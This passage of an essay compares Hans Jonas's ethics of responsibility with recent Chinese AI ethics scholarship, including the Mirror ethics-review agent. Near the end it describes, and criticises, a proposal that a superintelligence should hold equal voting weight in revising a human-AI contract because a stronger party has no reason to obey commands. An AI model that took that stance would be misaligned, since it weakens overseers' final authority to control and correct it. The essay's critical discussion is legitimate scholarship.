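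Jonas's first duty to future people is to ensure that there will be human beings at all. The fair distribution of climate damage is a very different concern, because it assumes that later generations will exist and is about what burdens they should bear. Wang and colleagues also express a worry about human judgment that is closer to Jonas's concern with the essence of humanity, but they present it as a question of whether people today can trust a model.

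Wang and colleagues agree with Jonas that people should act before harm occurs. They consider it necessary to bring in ethical theory and norms early in a model's development, for much the same reason that the 2011 nanoethics review favoured early assessment. But their stated purpose is to promote AI's development within legal and ethical limits. They discuss restricting access, staging a release and stopping particular uses, but they set no rule for refusing a technology altogether. Jonas's priority of the bad prognosis is such a rule for the extreme case.

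Not all Chinese advice on AI shares this omission. In a 2026 interview with the *People's Daily* Overseas Edition, *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* ("When Technology Challenges Ethics, How Can Governance Keep Up?"), Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University recommended red lines for risks that come from the technology itself, such as loss of control. He took his model from the editing of human reproductive cells, where he would set a forbidden zone while the consequences are unknown and proceed once knowledge has matured. Although this ban is provisional and he warned against regulating new problems too tightly at the start, Liang, like Jonas, treats ignorance of the consequences as a reason to stop.

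### Sorting risks and raising models

Wang's later work is more precise about how to steer AI. In *ESG视角下人工智能大模型风险识别与治理模型* ("Identifying and Governing the Risks of Large AI Models from an ESG Perspective"), Shi, Wang and Wang (2024) adopt a framework that investors use to judge companies by their environmental, social and governance record. They call for combining technical measures with new institutions, and they choose among four strategies (release, control, pilot and iteration) according to how long a risk lasts and how widely it spreads.

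Jonas thought modern technology was new in the duration and reach of its effects, so this classification brings long-term consequences into ordinary regulation more directly than the 2022 paper did. A chatbot's bad restaurant recommendation affects one evening, while a biased model that sets pensions could affect millions of people for decades. But two risks with the same duration and reach can differ in whether anyone can undo the damage, and Jonas would also ask whether humanity itself was at stake. None of the four strategies is to refuse a technology, although strict control could keep a model off the market in practice.

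Models might also become moral enough to need less control. Wang, Wang, Cao and colleagues examine this possibility in *Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (2025). They compare reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer, with John Dewey's account of how people develop morally. For Dewey, experience shapes impulses into habits, and habits form a character. Their tests start from a case about a beating and cover basic moral understanding, judgment in dilemmas and moral behaviour.

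Wang and her co-authors found that successive GPT models had improved significantly, which they attribute to learning from experience with human support. They conclude that the models still do not reach the stage of character, possibly because they lack self-consciousness, and that society therefore needs external governance and law. The tests covered models available by 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. Higher scores alone would not refute the conclusion, because they may reflect good habits without character. For the same reason, the tests cannot show that character is missing, and the argument depends on a claim about consciousness that is difficult to check.

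To take Jonas's example of the newborn, a parent's task largely ends when the child can take on responsibilities of its own. If Wang is right, a model trained with human feedback never reaches that point, so its developers cannot hand their responsibility over to it, however well it behaves.

### Who makes the final decision

Wang drew a similar practical conclusion in a lecture on 19 December 2025 at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. According to the report by its host institute, AI-HSS (2025), she discussed three ways technology might improve people's morals. Drugs or gene editing might change character but could interfere with free will. Virtual reality might build moral understanding through immersive experience, with some risk of mind control. AI could make moral decisions for people, advise them, or question them as Socrates did.

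Wang insisted that AI should help people decide better without replacing or controlling them, and that humans must keep the final decision. She also said that value-sensitive design should resolve ethical conflicts, that algorithms need regulation and that companies have ethical duties. Jonas had raised a related worry about drugs and electrodes that control behaviour, since people whose conduct is engineered by others may behave well without being responsible. The Socratic use of AI fits Jonas's view best because the person still has to find reasons. Keeping the final decision is a weaker safeguard, since a person can formally keep it while approving every recommendation without thinking.

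Mirror, an AI agent for reviewing the ethics of research projects, is a test case from Wang's own institute. Fudan presented it in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025) lists Wang among the six people who unveiled Mirror and her institute among its joint developers, but does not describe her contribution to the design. Fudan University's *Guoyu Wang* (2026) confirms that she has directed the institute since November 2022, but does not list Mirror among her projects or publications. The evidence therefore supports only the claims that she leads an institute that helped develop Mirror and that she publicly endorsed it.

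Mirror uses a model with 8 billion parameters, which the developers trained further on data from ethics reviews. The system regularly collects new policies and regulations, organises them by field and matches the relevant rules to a project's documents. It then labels the level of risk, points to the passages that caused concern and drafts a report for human experts. Fudan University and its affiliated Zhongshan Hospital have piloted Mirror. The university reports that Mirror was more accurate and professional than leading Chinese and international models, but gives no figures.

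Mirror partly fits Jonas's duty to find out as much as possible about consequences, because a program can find things that a committee with hundreds of applications to read will miss. If Mirror checks the consent forms, the committee has more time to ask whether the experiment should take place. Its developers also describe it as support for experts, which fits Wang's insistence that humans make the decisions.

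The harder problem is that Mirror compares projects with existing rules, while Jonas started from the observation that new technology goes beyond what inherited rules cover. A project could satisfy every regulation and still create a danger that no regulator has imagined. Past reviews are a poor guide to such a danger, and finding it requires the kind of thought experiment that Jonas called the heuristics of fear. A committee that stops at a clean report would meet its formal responsibility, since it could show that it followed procedure, but would neglect its substantive responsibility.

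Wang's 2022 paper provides a second objection. If many universities adopted the same review system, their committees would share its blind spots, and sending a project to a second committee would add little protection. Committees could reduce this danger by writing down their own concerns before they read the program's report and by regularly reviewing some projects without the program. Mirror is compatible with Jonas's view of responsibility when used this way, but it would not be if it replaced the committee's judgment, because the people with the power to approve an experiment must answer for it.

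### Two other accounts of responsibility

Some recent Chinese work uses similar words but departs further from Jonas. Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026), in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms*, take their theory from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. They argue that AI affects moral life by drawing attention to some things and away from others, and by encouraging some actions and discouraging others. They therefore see responsibility as spread across a network of designers, users, technical systems and social conditions. Like Wang, they recommend value-sensitive design and attention to a system's whole life, but they want an ethics that goes beyond human-centredness.

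Their account describes accidents with driver-assistance systems well, since the manufacturer's choices and the driver's fading attention may both contribute. It is less helpful when each party blames another part of the network. Jonas ties responsibility to power, so he would ask who could have prevented the harm. A technical system may help explain an accident, but it cannot compensate the victim or resolve to do better.

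Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) go further in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), a report that Wang's institute published jointly with another Fudan centre. Wang is not in the writing group, but the conclusion cites her three levels of governance. Yang and colleagues argue that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) would change the structure of human existence. They call the danger "spherical" because people would live inside relationships with AI that reshape their thoughts and feelings, and so people could not treat the danger as an external hazard with a measurable probability.

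Yang and colleagues' remedy is a contract between humans and AI. When a system faces conflicting duties, such as breaking down a door to rescue someone and respecting the owner's property, it would suspend the decision and refer it to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee's decision would be final. An "ethicist AI" would monitor the contract for gaps and call the parties together to revise it. In these revisions, a superintelligence would have the same voting weight as a human being because, they argue, a stronger party has no reason to obey mere commands. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's final authority, since whoever can change the contract can change the committee's powers. Equal voting weight also conflicts with Wang's demand that humans keep the final decision.

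Yang and colleagues argue for early action with a story from the ancient Chinese text *Han Feizi*, in which a physician warns a ruler about a disease while it is still in the skin and easy to cure. Yet they mostly discuss how to live with superintelligence once it exists. They cite the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, only to show that the problem has become real. Jonas would have started with the prohibition. He would also have objected to the contract, because his ethics begins with people who cannot bargain, and Yang and colleagues include no one to speak for the unborn among the parties who would revise it.
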